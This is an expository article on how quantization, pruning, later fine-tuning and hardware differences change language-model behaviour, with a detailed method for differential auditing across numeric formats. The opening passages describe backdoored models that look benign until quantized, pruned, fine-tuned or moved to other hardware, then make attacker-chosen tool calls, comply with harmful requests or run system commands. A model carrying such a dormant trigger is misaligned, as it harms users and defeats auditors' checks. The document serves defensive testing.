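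Even the calibration text affected how often the attack worked. With GPTQ, the tool-choosing adapter made the attacker's choice on 97% of the targeted requests. When Li and colleagues changed only the calibration text, the rate fell to between 33% and 66%. A test record that lists only "4-bit GPTQ" is therefore incomplete. It also needs to identify the calibration data, the quantizer's other settings and the order in which the software combined the files.

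Pruning creates a similar problem. It saves computation by setting the less important weights to zero, so many different original models can share one pruned version. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could appear benign before pruning and behave harmfully afterward. In its tests, pruned models complied with up to 95.7% of harmful requests. Users do the pruning themselves after any audit of the downloaded files, often with a standard option in the inference software.

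Later fine-tuning also changes the weights after the audit, though not by rounding them. *Watch your steps* (2025) reports models that behaved well until users fine-tuned them on harmless data of their own. The users' choice of data and training method made little difference. An audit of the downloaded model would have missed the bad behaviour, and so would an inspection of the new training data.

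A model's behavior can change from one machine to another even when its weights stay the same. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration by the security company CertiK, a model stayed harmless on an NVIDIA graphics card but ran a system command on an Apple computer, because the two kinds of hardware produce slightly different results for the same calculations.

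## How much numeric formats differ when nobody has tampered

Two versions of the same model in different numeric formats almost always give different outputs on some inputs, even when nobody has tampered with either. An auditor who compares a 16-bit model with its 4-bit version therefore needs to know how many differences to expect without tampering.

### Where the disagreements come from

Quantization changes the weights, but outputs can differ even when the weights are identical. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens when another 1 is added. Adding the two 1s together first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258.

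The order often depends on how busy a server is. Inference software groups requests into batches to make full use of the graphics card, and the card splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on which other requests arrive at the same time, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also names the choice of low-level routines and their settings as causes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. Accuracy varied between them in the 16-bit formats but hardly at all in 32-bit.

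Rounding differences between numeric formats are tiny and usually have no visible effect. At temperature zero, they can change the output only when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 and FP16 versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 where two outputs first diverged and about 5.9 at matching points in outputs that agreed.

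Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batch size alone. They had a small Qwen2.5 model make 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text on its own and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 320 choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in 32-bit. Repeating the run without batches changed none of the choices.

The effect can also disappear under some settings. With texts of 384 tokens in BF16, a batch of 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps, while a batch of 32 did not change it at any step. With 512 tokens, no batch size tested had an effect. A measured rate of disagreement is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and text length.

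Random sampling adds further variation. An auditor can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, but the other sources remain.

### From one token to a whole answer

A changed token can alter everything after it, because the model continues from different text. Du and colleagues tested six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and found that switching between BF16 and FP16 changed at least one token in 49–100% of outputs, on the same hardware and at temperature zero. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs. People would call both formats full precision, and many would not consider switching between them a change to the model.

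Such high rates are less surprising given how many tokens an answer contains. The 320 changes in BF16 are about 1% of choices. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 100-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.99^100).

Many of the differences are only in wording. When Qwen2.5-3B ran in BF16 and FP16, 26.2% of the programs it wrote were identical, but they passed or failed the same tests on 97.6% of the problems. The model was less consistent on 100 maths problems, solving nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19% of the results changed while accuracy went from 27% to 28%. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved about two thirds of the problems with its own chat template, had 2% of its results change. Comparing exact text would flag most untampered models, so it makes more sense for an auditor to compare outcomes, such as whether the code works or whether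 the model refused.

### A measurement over 307,900 decisions

The largest of these comparisons avoids the problem of diverging text because its models generate none. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) describes a family of Chinese models that choose between listed answers. In October 2026, Yan and Guo compared the BF16 version of each model with a version in Q8_0, an 8-bit GGUF format, on 307,900 decisions.

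| Model size | Same answer | Right in BF16, wrong in Q8_0 | Wrong in BF16, right in Q8_0 | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 98.92% | 1,185 | 1,240 | +0.018 |
| 2 billion | 99.00% | 1,105 | 1,101 | −0.001 |
| 4 billion | 99.19% | 948 | 1,002 | +0.018 |

About one answer in a hundred changed, but accuracy stayed almost the same because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Agreement was lower, at 96.6–97.1%, on questions that asked for a rating, where neighbouring ratings often had similar probabilities.

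The comparison changed the software as well as the numeric format, because the BF16 models ran in Transformers and the Q8_0 models in llama.cpp. Yan and Guo therefore ran a control on 1,200 decisions with the 4B model. Moving the BF16 model from Transformers to llama.cpp preserved 99.17% of the answers. Converting it to Q8_0 within llama.cpp also preserved 99.17%. Each change altered about ten answers, so the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.5%, and the sample is too small to show that the two effects are equal. Still, an auditor who changes the program and the format together cannot attribute the differences to quantization alone.

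Other routine steps had effects of similar size. Merging an adapter into its base model changed 0.45–0.68% of answers, even though both versions used BF16. In another test, batching requests for efficiency added padding, the filler tokens that make inputs equally long. This changed three to seven of 630 answers, although many of those questions had nearly tied options.

### Equal accuracy can hide many flips

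A flip is a test item that one version of a model answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. Accuracy cannot reveal flips that cancel out, so *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, July 2026) proposed correctness agreement, the share of items that both versions answer correctly. The table shows an extreme case with 100 questions.

| | Quantized version right | Quantized version wrong | Total |
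|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both versions are 60% accurate, yet they differ on 80 of the 100 questions. Correctness agreement is only 20%. It would have been 60% if both had answered the same 60 questions correctly. Rababah and colleagues show that when two versions have the same accuracy a, correctness agreement can lie anywhere from 2a − 1 (or zero, if 2a − 1 is negative) to a.

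Correctness agreement does not give the flip rate directly, because it leaves out items that both versions answer wrongly. If the accuracies are a and b and the correctness agreement is c, the flip rate is a + b − 2c. Rababah and colleagues overlook this and interpret an agreement of 68.2% for Mistral-7B as a flip rate of 31.8%. The accuracies in that test were 80.8% and 71.0%, so the actual flip rate was 15.4%.

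Their most striking example is Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, a test in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. The original and a 6-bit version both scored 52%, but they were both right on only 29.4% of the questions (the correctness agreement), so 45.2% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Each question has only two options, however, so 52% is close to guessing, and two independent guessers with that accuracy would both be right on 27% of the questions. The result shows how unstable a model can be on questions it cannot answer, but it is little evidence about questions the model handles well.

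The test setup is also somewhat suspect. Llama-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 74.1% in the original version to 62.8% in the 8-bit version, then stayed at about 62% down to 4 bits. Rounding error should be much smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so a drop that appears all at once at 8 bits may come from a difference in software or prompting. Yan and Guo's figure of about 1% is probably a better guide to how 8-bit rounding affects a model that performs well on its task.

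### Lost refusals in honestly quantized models

Flips that cancel out matter to the users who receive the wrong answers, but some changes run mainly in one direction. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (June 2026) tested whether a quantized model that still writes well also still refuses harmful requests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format. Six were baselines at the highest precision available, and 45 were more heavily quantized versions in GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ.

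In nine versions, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while the quality score fell by no more than two points. The score measures how closely an output resembles a reference text. In a tenth version, the refusal rate also fell by at least 10 points, but the quality score fell by slightly more than two. The table shows six of these ten versions.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
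|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A team that checked only output quality could have approved all six. The nine included seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions. By contrast, GGUF formats from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than three points in every model, according to the language model that judged the replies. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items, and none of the ten versions changed classification.

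But Kadadekar ran each format in different software, using Ollama for GGUF and separate libraries for AWQ and GPTQ. Some of the lost refusals may come from the software, for example if one program applied the chat template differently. The cause would matter little to someone using the same format and software, but refusals lost because of the software would be a poor reason to reject AWQ or GPTQ in other software.

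*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured both changes in individual verdicts and changes in the overall rate of harmful replies, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Converting the models to 8 bits changed the verdict on 3–10% of harmful requests, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. At 4 bits, roughly twice as many verdicts changed.

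Two of the 4-bit models also showed a net shift, in opposite directions. In a test of how readily models continue a reply that has begun to comply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. In a test with disguised harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0%. The quantized Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

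Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have these effects. Random errors as large as the rounding error shifted the models by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the shift. The result therefore depended on the particular errors a quantizer made in a particular model. Q4_K_M, for instance, did not shift either model, while another 4-bit format with the same average number of bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B 4.1 points more likely to continue a harmful reply.

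Studies of quantized models reach conflicting conclusions. Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ tests but rose in Kaya's tests of a default 4-bit format. The two studies used different prompts, quantizers and software, so both results may well be correct. Both studies found that Q4_K_M had little effect on refusal, but this shared finding covers only models with at most about 7 billion parameters.

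### Bias after quantization

Studies of social bias have also found that average scores can stay stable while individual answers change. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and five quantized versions of each, on 13 sets of questions. Even when the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased.

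Uncertain answers were the most likely to change. On most question sets, fewer than 2% of confident answers flipped, compared with 10–21% of highly uncertain ones. An 8-bit method significantly changed about 2% of overall bias scores, while the four 4-bit methods changed 9–13%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Quantization also had opposite effects on different groups, which the averages don't show. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points while biased answers about men rose by 7 points. The changes in individual versions of different models ranged more widely, from a fall of 14.1 points to a rise of 18.6. The tool that labelled free-text answers reported too many changes on some question sets, so Hua and colleagues treat those flip rates as upper limits. All the questions were in English.

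*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported tests of quantized models in eight languages. The models passed the usual checks on refusals and multiple-choice bias questions but produced unprompted stereotypes in 24–27% of open-ended answers, which shows that those checks can miss stereotypes. The rate was similar at every level of compression, so the tests don't show that quantization caused the stereotypes.

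The full study, Ferrara's *QuantiBias* (2026), compares quantized versions of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B with their BF16 originals. It also includes Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model trained from the Qwen model. In one test, the models had to continue an article that opened with a stereotype. An answer counts as a rebuttal if it challenges or corrects the stereotype or declines to continue.

| Model | Bits in the name | Measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals (points) | Change in endorsements (points) |
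|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3 | 4.31 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2 | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1 | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 |

Compressing the models to as few as 4.0 measured bits per weight changed little. At 2.8 bits and below, rebuttals fell by 25 to 54 points, with the largest drop in a Qwen version at 2.27 bits. The two most compressed Qwen versions often just repeated the opening of the article, whereas Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often. The size of the Gemma effect is uncertain because a second judge found that rebuttals fell by only 9.8 points and endorsements rose by 5.0 points.

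The eight-language requests showed a smaller effect. Endorsements rose by less than three points in every version tested, although rebuttals fell by 12–13 points in the two models that still produced text at very low precision. On 9–13% of prompts, Qwen's 8-bit to 4-bit versions changed whether any of five sampled answers endorsed a stereotype, no more than sampling alone would produce. Letting Qwen reason before it answered had a much larger effect, lowering endorsements by 9.5 to 15.1 points.

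In the full study, format names overstated how much models had been compressed. Both "3-bit" versions measured more than four bits per weight, because quantizers keep some parts of a model at higher precision. This corrects the August article, which said that format names understate compression.

Ferrara found stable results at about 4 bits, while Hua and colleagues found frequent changes. Ferrara tested larger models and used GGUF formats that vary the precision within a file, whereas Hua and colleagues mostly used methods that give nearly all weights 4 bits. Either difference could explain the contrast. Language may also matter. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that English scores were steadier than those in other languages on a question-answering test of bias, but varied more than French scores on a test of stereotyped sentences.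 A check in English alone could miss changes that affect users of other languages.

### What ordinary drift means for an audit

Ordinary differences between numeric formats can easily hide a small planted change. Suppose an auditor gives 10,000 prompts to a BF16 model and its 8-bit version, and quantization alone flips 1% of the verdicts. The auditor should expect about 100 flips, though chance could plausibly put the number anywhere from 80 to 120. If an attacker had planted a behaviour that changed ten more verdicts, the total would still look normal. The auditor would have to examine which verdicts changed and in which direction, because the count alone couldn't distinguish tampering from quantization.

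Even a large change can occur without tampering. In the tampered GGUF model that Egashira and colleagues tested, the share of insecure code rose from 0.1% to 80%, far beyond the change in most untampered models. But Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell 68 points after an ordinary GPTQ conversion. An auditor who finds such a gap has good reason to keep the model out of service, but needs other evidence before accusing its publisher.

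Differences between numeric formats are a reason to test a model even when nobody has tampered with it. A chatbot that has stopped refusing dangerous requests can harm its users whether an attacker or rounding caused the change, and getting the file from a trustworthy publisher doesn't protect against rounding. Yan and Guo found that only about 1% of their models' answers changed, but they still advise anyone who relies on decision thresholds to validate the exact file they deploy.

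## Differential testing across numeric formats in staging

Differential testing means running the same inputs through two versions of a system and looking for differences in the outputs. An auditor can use it to check whether a model that passed its tests in the published numeric format behaves the same way in the format it will run in. The usual place to do this is a staging environment, a copy of the production setup in which nothing touches real users or accounts. If an agent makes a malicious tool call there, the call reaches a dummy service.

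The procedure has eight steps:

1. Record the exact production configuration and the hash of every file.
2. Load the same weights in the published format and in each format the organisation will deploy.
3. Fix the prompts, chat template and decoding settings.
4. Run every prompt in every format and keep the outputs in pairs.
5. Judge each output with an oracle, the rule that decides what counts as a failure or a difference.
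6. Put a trusted model of the same family through the same conversions as a control.
7. Compare the results with thresholds chosen before the test.
8. Repeat the test after any change of quantizer, software or hardware.

### Recording the production configuration

A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes. Hashes identify the weights, tokenizer, chat template and adapter, but not how the server runs them. The record must also include the quantizer with its settings and calibration text, the order in which the software combines the base model and adapter, the inference software version, the type of graphics card, the system prompt and the available tools.

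It is easy to overlook the format of the KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. Some servers quantize this cache to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests of six models on 520 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with about 50 of the 328 requests it had previously refused, but its total refusals fell by only six because it refused others it had previously answered. Mistral-Small-24B lost no refusals at the same setting.

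Batch size matters too, especially for quantizers that round activations as well as weights, such as LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method in the Transformers library. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave six small models the same 500 questions in different batch arrangements. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8–6.4% of the 8-bit answers and at most 0.6% of the FP16 answers. In two models, it changed more answers than converting from FP16 to 8 bits did. NF4, which rounds only the weights, was about as stable as FP16.

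An auditor who sends requests one at a time may therefore get 8-bit answers that differ from those a busy production server gives. Overall rates are steadier than individual answers. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled 520 harmful requests, 35 of one 8-bit model's refusal verdicts changed, but its refusal rate was 9.2 percentage points higher than in FP16 in one order and 10.0 points higher in the other.

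The system prompt should also match production. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that identifies a served model by how it uses tools. Adding an agent framework's system prompt made the test wrongly reject two of six unchanged models. Two rival tests wrongly rejected four and six of them.

### Loading the same weights in each format

The reference is the model in its published format, which is usually BF16 but can be a low-precision one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a mixed 4-bit format from the start. An auditor of that model has no original 16-bit version to look for.

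The other versions should come from the same hashed weights, converted with the tool and settings that production uses. If production will run a repackager's file, the auditor should test both that exact file and an independent conversion of the developer's original.

Auditors should test each version in the software used in production. Kübler and colleagues ran a set of benchmarks in the inference program vLLM, where a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B had an accuracy of 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the BF16 original. A spot check of the same 4-bit files in Transformers showed a much smaller drop, which suggests a bug in vLLM. An auditor who used only Transformers would have missed most of the drop in vLLM.

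The auditor should also run the reference twice in the same format to see how many verdicts change between identical runs. Kübler and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. Repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of the verdicts. Switching inference software flipped 2.8%, and switching to another type of graphics card flipped 2.7%. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any of these runs. If the published format normally runs in different software from that used in production, running it in both shows how many flips the software causes.

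### When only quantized files exist

Some publishers release only quantized files. An auditor cannot reconstruct the full-precision weights from them because many originals round to the same quantized version.

Converting a 4-bit file back to 16 bits only stores the rounded values in a larger format. To check an experiment, Kaya made 16-bit copies of two 4-bit models, and the copies chose the same first token as the 4-bit models on at least 99.5% of prompts. Comparing a file with its own 16-bit copy can reveal software faults, but it can't show how the publisher's original would have behaved.

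If the quantized files come from a repackager, the best option is to find the developer's original and convert it with the same quantizer. The bytes will probably differ for innocent reasons, so the auditor should compare how the two models behave. If no original is available, the auditor can ask the publisher for one or use the highest-precision quantized file as the reference. An 8-bit reference is better than none, but a backdoor that quantization activates may already be active in it. An 8-bit and a 4-bit file could then agree because both are harmful.

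The auditor then has to rely more on absolute tests, which compare the outputs with correct answers and with a trusted model's outputs. These tests can still show that the quantized file is fit for a particular use, and the organisation will run that file, not the missing original.

### Fixing the prompts, template and decoding

The prompts should include a sample of the requests the organisation expects, harmful requests the model should refuse, and tasks that use each available tool. They should also vary conditions that might act as a trigger, such as the date and the system prompt. Sorting the prompts in advance by topic or correct answer makes it easier to notice changes that affect only one kind of request.

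Both formats must receive exactly the same text. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) reports that changing the prompt template moved a model's accuracy by 2–10 points on a general knowledge test, while the largest difference between FP16 and 4-bit versions in any test was 3.2 points. Each template had only 50 questions, so some of the spread may be chance, but the wording could still hide the effect of quantization. A template can also change without anyone editing it. Llama 3.2's default template includes a date, which Kaya fixed so that runs on different days would be comparable.

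Testing first at temperature zero makes it easier to attribute a difference in output to the numeric format. If production uses a higher temperature, a second round at that setting, with several replies to each prompt, shows how often users would see a failure.

The limit on reply length needs to be set carefully. Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens, and in one test 85% of the replies from one 4-bit model reached that limit. Many of these began like refusals and then started to comply just before the cut. The automated judge and the human labels disagreed on 28% of the truncated replies, compared with 13% of the complete ones.

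### Deciding what counts as a difference

The wording of replies often changes even in untampered models, so a test oracle should check the outcome instead. The outcome may be whether a chatbot refused, which tool an agent called, or whether a coding assistant's code is secure.

The simplest refusal oracle searches for phrases such as "I can't help". Abbas and colleagues found that one keyword list missed every refusal from a model family that used curly apostrophes where the list had straight ones. It also missed refusals that came after a long introduction. The list found a third of the refusals in a sample that deliberately included many such cases, and 60% of the refusals in the rest of the sample. WildGuard, a language model trained to classify replies, found 95%.

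An oracle can show a change that did not happen if its error rate depends on the format. If its error rate is the same in both formats, it can only make a real change look smaller. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in both formats, but the oracle recognises 90% of the refusals at 16 bits and only 70% at 4 bits, because the wording has changed. The measured refusal rate falls from 72% to 56%, although the model refuses as often as before.

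Kadadekar found that quantized models with weaker refusals also tended to lose their standard opening phrases and write longer refusal-like text. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, an improved keyword list recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits across eight models, but calibration with human labels reduced the estimate to 3.6 points.

The best remedy is for people to read the pairs on which the oracle's verdicts differ, plus a random sample of those on which they match, without knowing which format produced each reply. Kaya did this for the Qwen model that became more likely to continue a harmful reply at 4 bits. The increase was 6.2 points by the automated judge's labels and 19.4 by the human labels, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for the latter. Human labels have errors too. Kaya was the only labeller, and the two annotators in the study by Abbas and colleagues often disagreed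 before settling on a final label.

Tool calls are easier to judge because the oracle can compare their function, arguments and destination with a list of acceptable calls. It should check every call the agent makes, because the SilentCall agents usually made the correct call as well as the malicious one. Some changes between formats will be innocent. The *AgentProv* test accepted 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as equivalent to the originals, but at 4 bits it accepted only the Qwen model.

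For code, the auditor can run the output from both formats through a static analyser, which searches source code for known insecure patterns. The code should also pass ordinary functional tests, because a program that does nothing would pass the analyser.

Token probabilities are more sensitive than any of these verdicts. A model whose probability of refusing falls from 90% to 60% may still refuse at temperature zero, but it has moved closer to complying. The comparison should focus on the tokens that settle the outcome, such as the first words of a refusal or the name of a tool, because an average over ordinary text can miss a change in safety. Kaya's version of Llama-3.2-3B, made with half the usual 4-bit rounding error, predicted ordinary replies almost as well as the original but complied with disguised harmful requests 5.8 points less often.

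The measured difference also depends on the text used for testing. Firefly is an open-source tool that quantizes models and compares the results. Its developer reports that quantized versions of Gemma 4 appeared 581% worse than the original at predicting raw text but only 3% worse on the chats they were meant to handle.

The auditor should choose the oracle before seeing any results. When Abbas and colleagues tested one small model on 2,000 questions, quantizing it to 4 bits appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points under one common scoring rule and lower it by 13.6 points under another. An auditor who tried both could have reported whichever result seemed more convenient.

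### Counting flips in pairs

The auditor runs the same prompts in both formats and can therefore compare the answers prompt by prompt. The table shows an invented example with 2,000 harmful requests. The suspect model refuses 1,800 of them in BF16 and 1,760 at 4 bits.

| | Suspect model | Trusted control |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 1,940 | 1,980 |
| Refuses only in BF16 | 50 | 10 |
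| Refuses only at 4 bits | 10 | 10 |
| Net loss of refusals | 40 | 0 |
| McNemar statistic | 26.7 | 0 |

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the prompts on which the verdict flipped. If quantization has no overall effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). For the suspect model this is 40²/60, or 26.7, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The control's 20 flips split evenly, so its statistic is zero.

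The formula is an approximation that works less well with few flips. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend an exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly. In the example, the chance of 50 or more losses in 60 fair tosses is about one in 12 million.

Ignoring the pairs would waste much of this evidence. A standard comparison of two independent groups, with 1,800 and 1,760 refusals out of 2,000 each, gives a difference of about two standard errors, which is barely significant at the 5% level. The paired test gives a difference of more than five standard errors because it removes the variation between easy and hard prompts.

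The total number of flips is a poor measure of harm. Kübler and colleagues tested two 8-bit configurations of Llama 3.1 8B that flipped similar shares of answers, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original, while the second, which quantized the KV cache but not the weights, lost 0.79 points of accuracy. A limit of 5% flips would have rejected both, and a limit of two points of lost accuracy would have passed both. The paired test flagged only the less accurate one.

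### A trusted model as a control

A significant result shows that the conversion changed the model's behaviour, but ordinary quantization can do that too. Comparison with a control model helps the auditor judge how unusual the change is. For a suspect fine-tune, a good control would be the base developer's official release or, better still, a trusted fine-tune for the same task. The auditor has to use the same quantizer, software and prompts for both models.

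In the example, the suspect model lost 40 more refusals than the control. If the two models' flips are independent, the standard error of that difference is roughly the square root of their total, 80, or about nine. The gap is about 4.5 standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance variation in the prompts.

A difference in behavior between formats could still be an accident of rounding. The random errors that Kaya added to Llama-3.2-3B changed its compliance with disguised harmful requests by −7.3 to +6.5 points, so several controls are much better than one. An auditor with only one trusted model can quantize it with different settings, or add random errors of the right size, to get some idea of the normal range.

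An 8-bit version of the suspect model is also worth including to measure ordinary noise, but it cannot rule out tampering because some backdoors activate at 8 bits.

### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts needed depends on whether one failure is enough to reject the model. An honest agent should practically never send a password to an unknown server, so a single such call would be enough. For a 95% chance of seeing a difference at least once, a tester needs 299 prompts if it appears on 1% of them and 2,995 if it appears on 0.1%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

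These numbers are too small when untampered models show the same kind of difference. Ordinary rounding can cause a lost refusal or a wrong answer, so a single case is weak evidence of tampering. The auditor has to detect an excess of changes in one direction, which takes more data.

In May 2026, Zhuang and colleagues adapted a standard formula to comparisons between FP16 and 4-bit NF4 models. For a test at the 5% level, the smallest change that can be detected with 80% probability is at most 2.8 × √(d/m), where m is the number of paired prompts and d is the share on which the two formats give different verdicts.

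| Paired prompts | Verdicts differ on 5% | Verdicts differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

With only 100 prompts and 10% disagreement, the smallest detectable change is 8.9 points. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many prompts. The auditor should estimate the disagreement rate, d, before the test, using a small pilot or a cautious guess, and then check the estimate against the actual rate.

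The formula assumes that prompts are independent and outputs are deterministic. Fifty rewordings of one request provide much less information than fifty unrelated requests. The bound is also conservative, so a test may detect a smaller change, but with less than the planned 80% probability.

Zhuang and colleagues could not fully apply the formula to their own data because they had not kept the individual answers and so did not know how often the formats disagreed. Their largest observed difference, 3.2 points on 500 questions, is detectable if the formats disagreed on 5% of questions but not if they disagreed on 10%. An auditor should save every pair of outputs and report the flips in each direction as well as the two averages.

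Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on about 12,000 questions, with some randomness, and removed those whose result never changed. This cut the test almost in half while keeping 86–89% of the flips that two real conversions had caused.

Removing prompts that look stable in ten trial runs works well for measuring ordinary loss of quality, but it is risky in a security audit. A tampered model could confidently refuse a request every time at full precision and comply every time after quantization. That request would look stable in the trial runs, so the auditor would remove it. Prompts that test for serious harm should stay in the set even if the model's responses to them never seem to change.

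### Setting thresholds

The plan should state in advance what will block the deployment, because an auditor who sets the threshold after seeing the results may be tempted to choose one that the model passes. For severe and unambiguous failures, such as an unauthorised tool call, a sensible limit is zero. For refusals and accuracy, the plan can use the controls to help set the largest acceptable loss in each group of prompts.

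Finding no significant difference is not enough for a pass, because a small test may miss a real one. Kaya used a stricter rule, counting two versions as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within five points of zero. In the invented example, the control's interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.4 points, so it would meet even a one-point limit. The suspect model's loss has an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.6 points, so it would fail a one-point limit but pass a five-point one, even though the loss is highly significant. The organisation has to decide how much loss it can accept, and five points would be generous for a safety filter.

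Testing several formats with several oracles produces false alarms. Four formats and five oracles make 20 comparisons. If these are independent and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

Holm's method corrects for this. The auditor sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if nothing had changed, from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by 20, the next below 0.05 divided by 19, and so on until one fails. The suspect model's result would easily remain significant. In a weaker result from Kaya, an 8-bit Llama model's compliance fell with a p-value of 0.027, but this rose to 0.11 after correction for four tests and was no longer significant.

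An auditor can also combine results from several task sets. Kübler and colleagues propose one test that pools all the flips and another that looks for the most striking drop on any single set. Pooling is better at finding a small loss spread across all tasks. The second test is probably more useful against tampering, because an attacker may target one task and leave the rest unchanged.

The whole comparison has to run again whenever the quantizer, calibration set, driver or inference software changes. This is easier if it is part of the automated checks that already run before each release. Firefly, for example, can run such a check and stop a release when a quantized model's internal values differ too much from the reference. Its developer also found it necessary to test the final served file, because one correction that had reduced 8-bit rounding errors during measurement had no effect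 in the format the server loaded.

### PrecisionDiff and directed search

The tests so far use prompts chosen without regard to where the two formats are likely to disagree. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PrecisionDiff as an automated framework for finding disagreements that ordinary tests miss. It runs the same model in two formats and repeatedly adjusts a prompt, using the models' internal calculations to guide it towards one that the model refuses in one format and complies with in the other.

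The researchers started from 50 harmful requests and allowed up to 500 adjustments for each. They counted a success when the lower-precision version complied and the higher-precision version refused. When comparing BF16 with FP16, they treated BF16 as the higher-precision format.

| Model | BF16 and FP16 | INT16 and INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 100% |
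| Vicuna 7B | 94% | 100% |
| Average | 84.0% | 99.5% |

Undirected methods found far fewer disagreements. With a limit of 200 adjustments, random search succeeded on 2% of requests for Vicuna and none for Llama 2, while PrecisionDiff succeeded on 72% and 68%. When the researchers loaded both copies in the same format, the outputs were identical, so the disagreements came from the difference in format.

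The results show that a tiny numerical difference can change whether a model refuses certain inputs. The success rates do not measure how often users would encounter such disagreements, because the search creates unusual text that few people would type, and a request counts as a success if any one of its many adjusted prompts produces a disagreement. A success also does not suggest tampering, since nobody had tampered with these models.

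All four models in the table date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. Wang and colleagues also tested the 2024 model Llama 3 8B and reported success rates of 96–100%, but they used random sampling, so chance may have caused some of the differences. Their oracle looked only for typical opening phrases in the first sentence, a kind of check that misjudged many refusals for Abbas and colleagues. Wang and colleagues did not test 4-bit formats in these comparisons.

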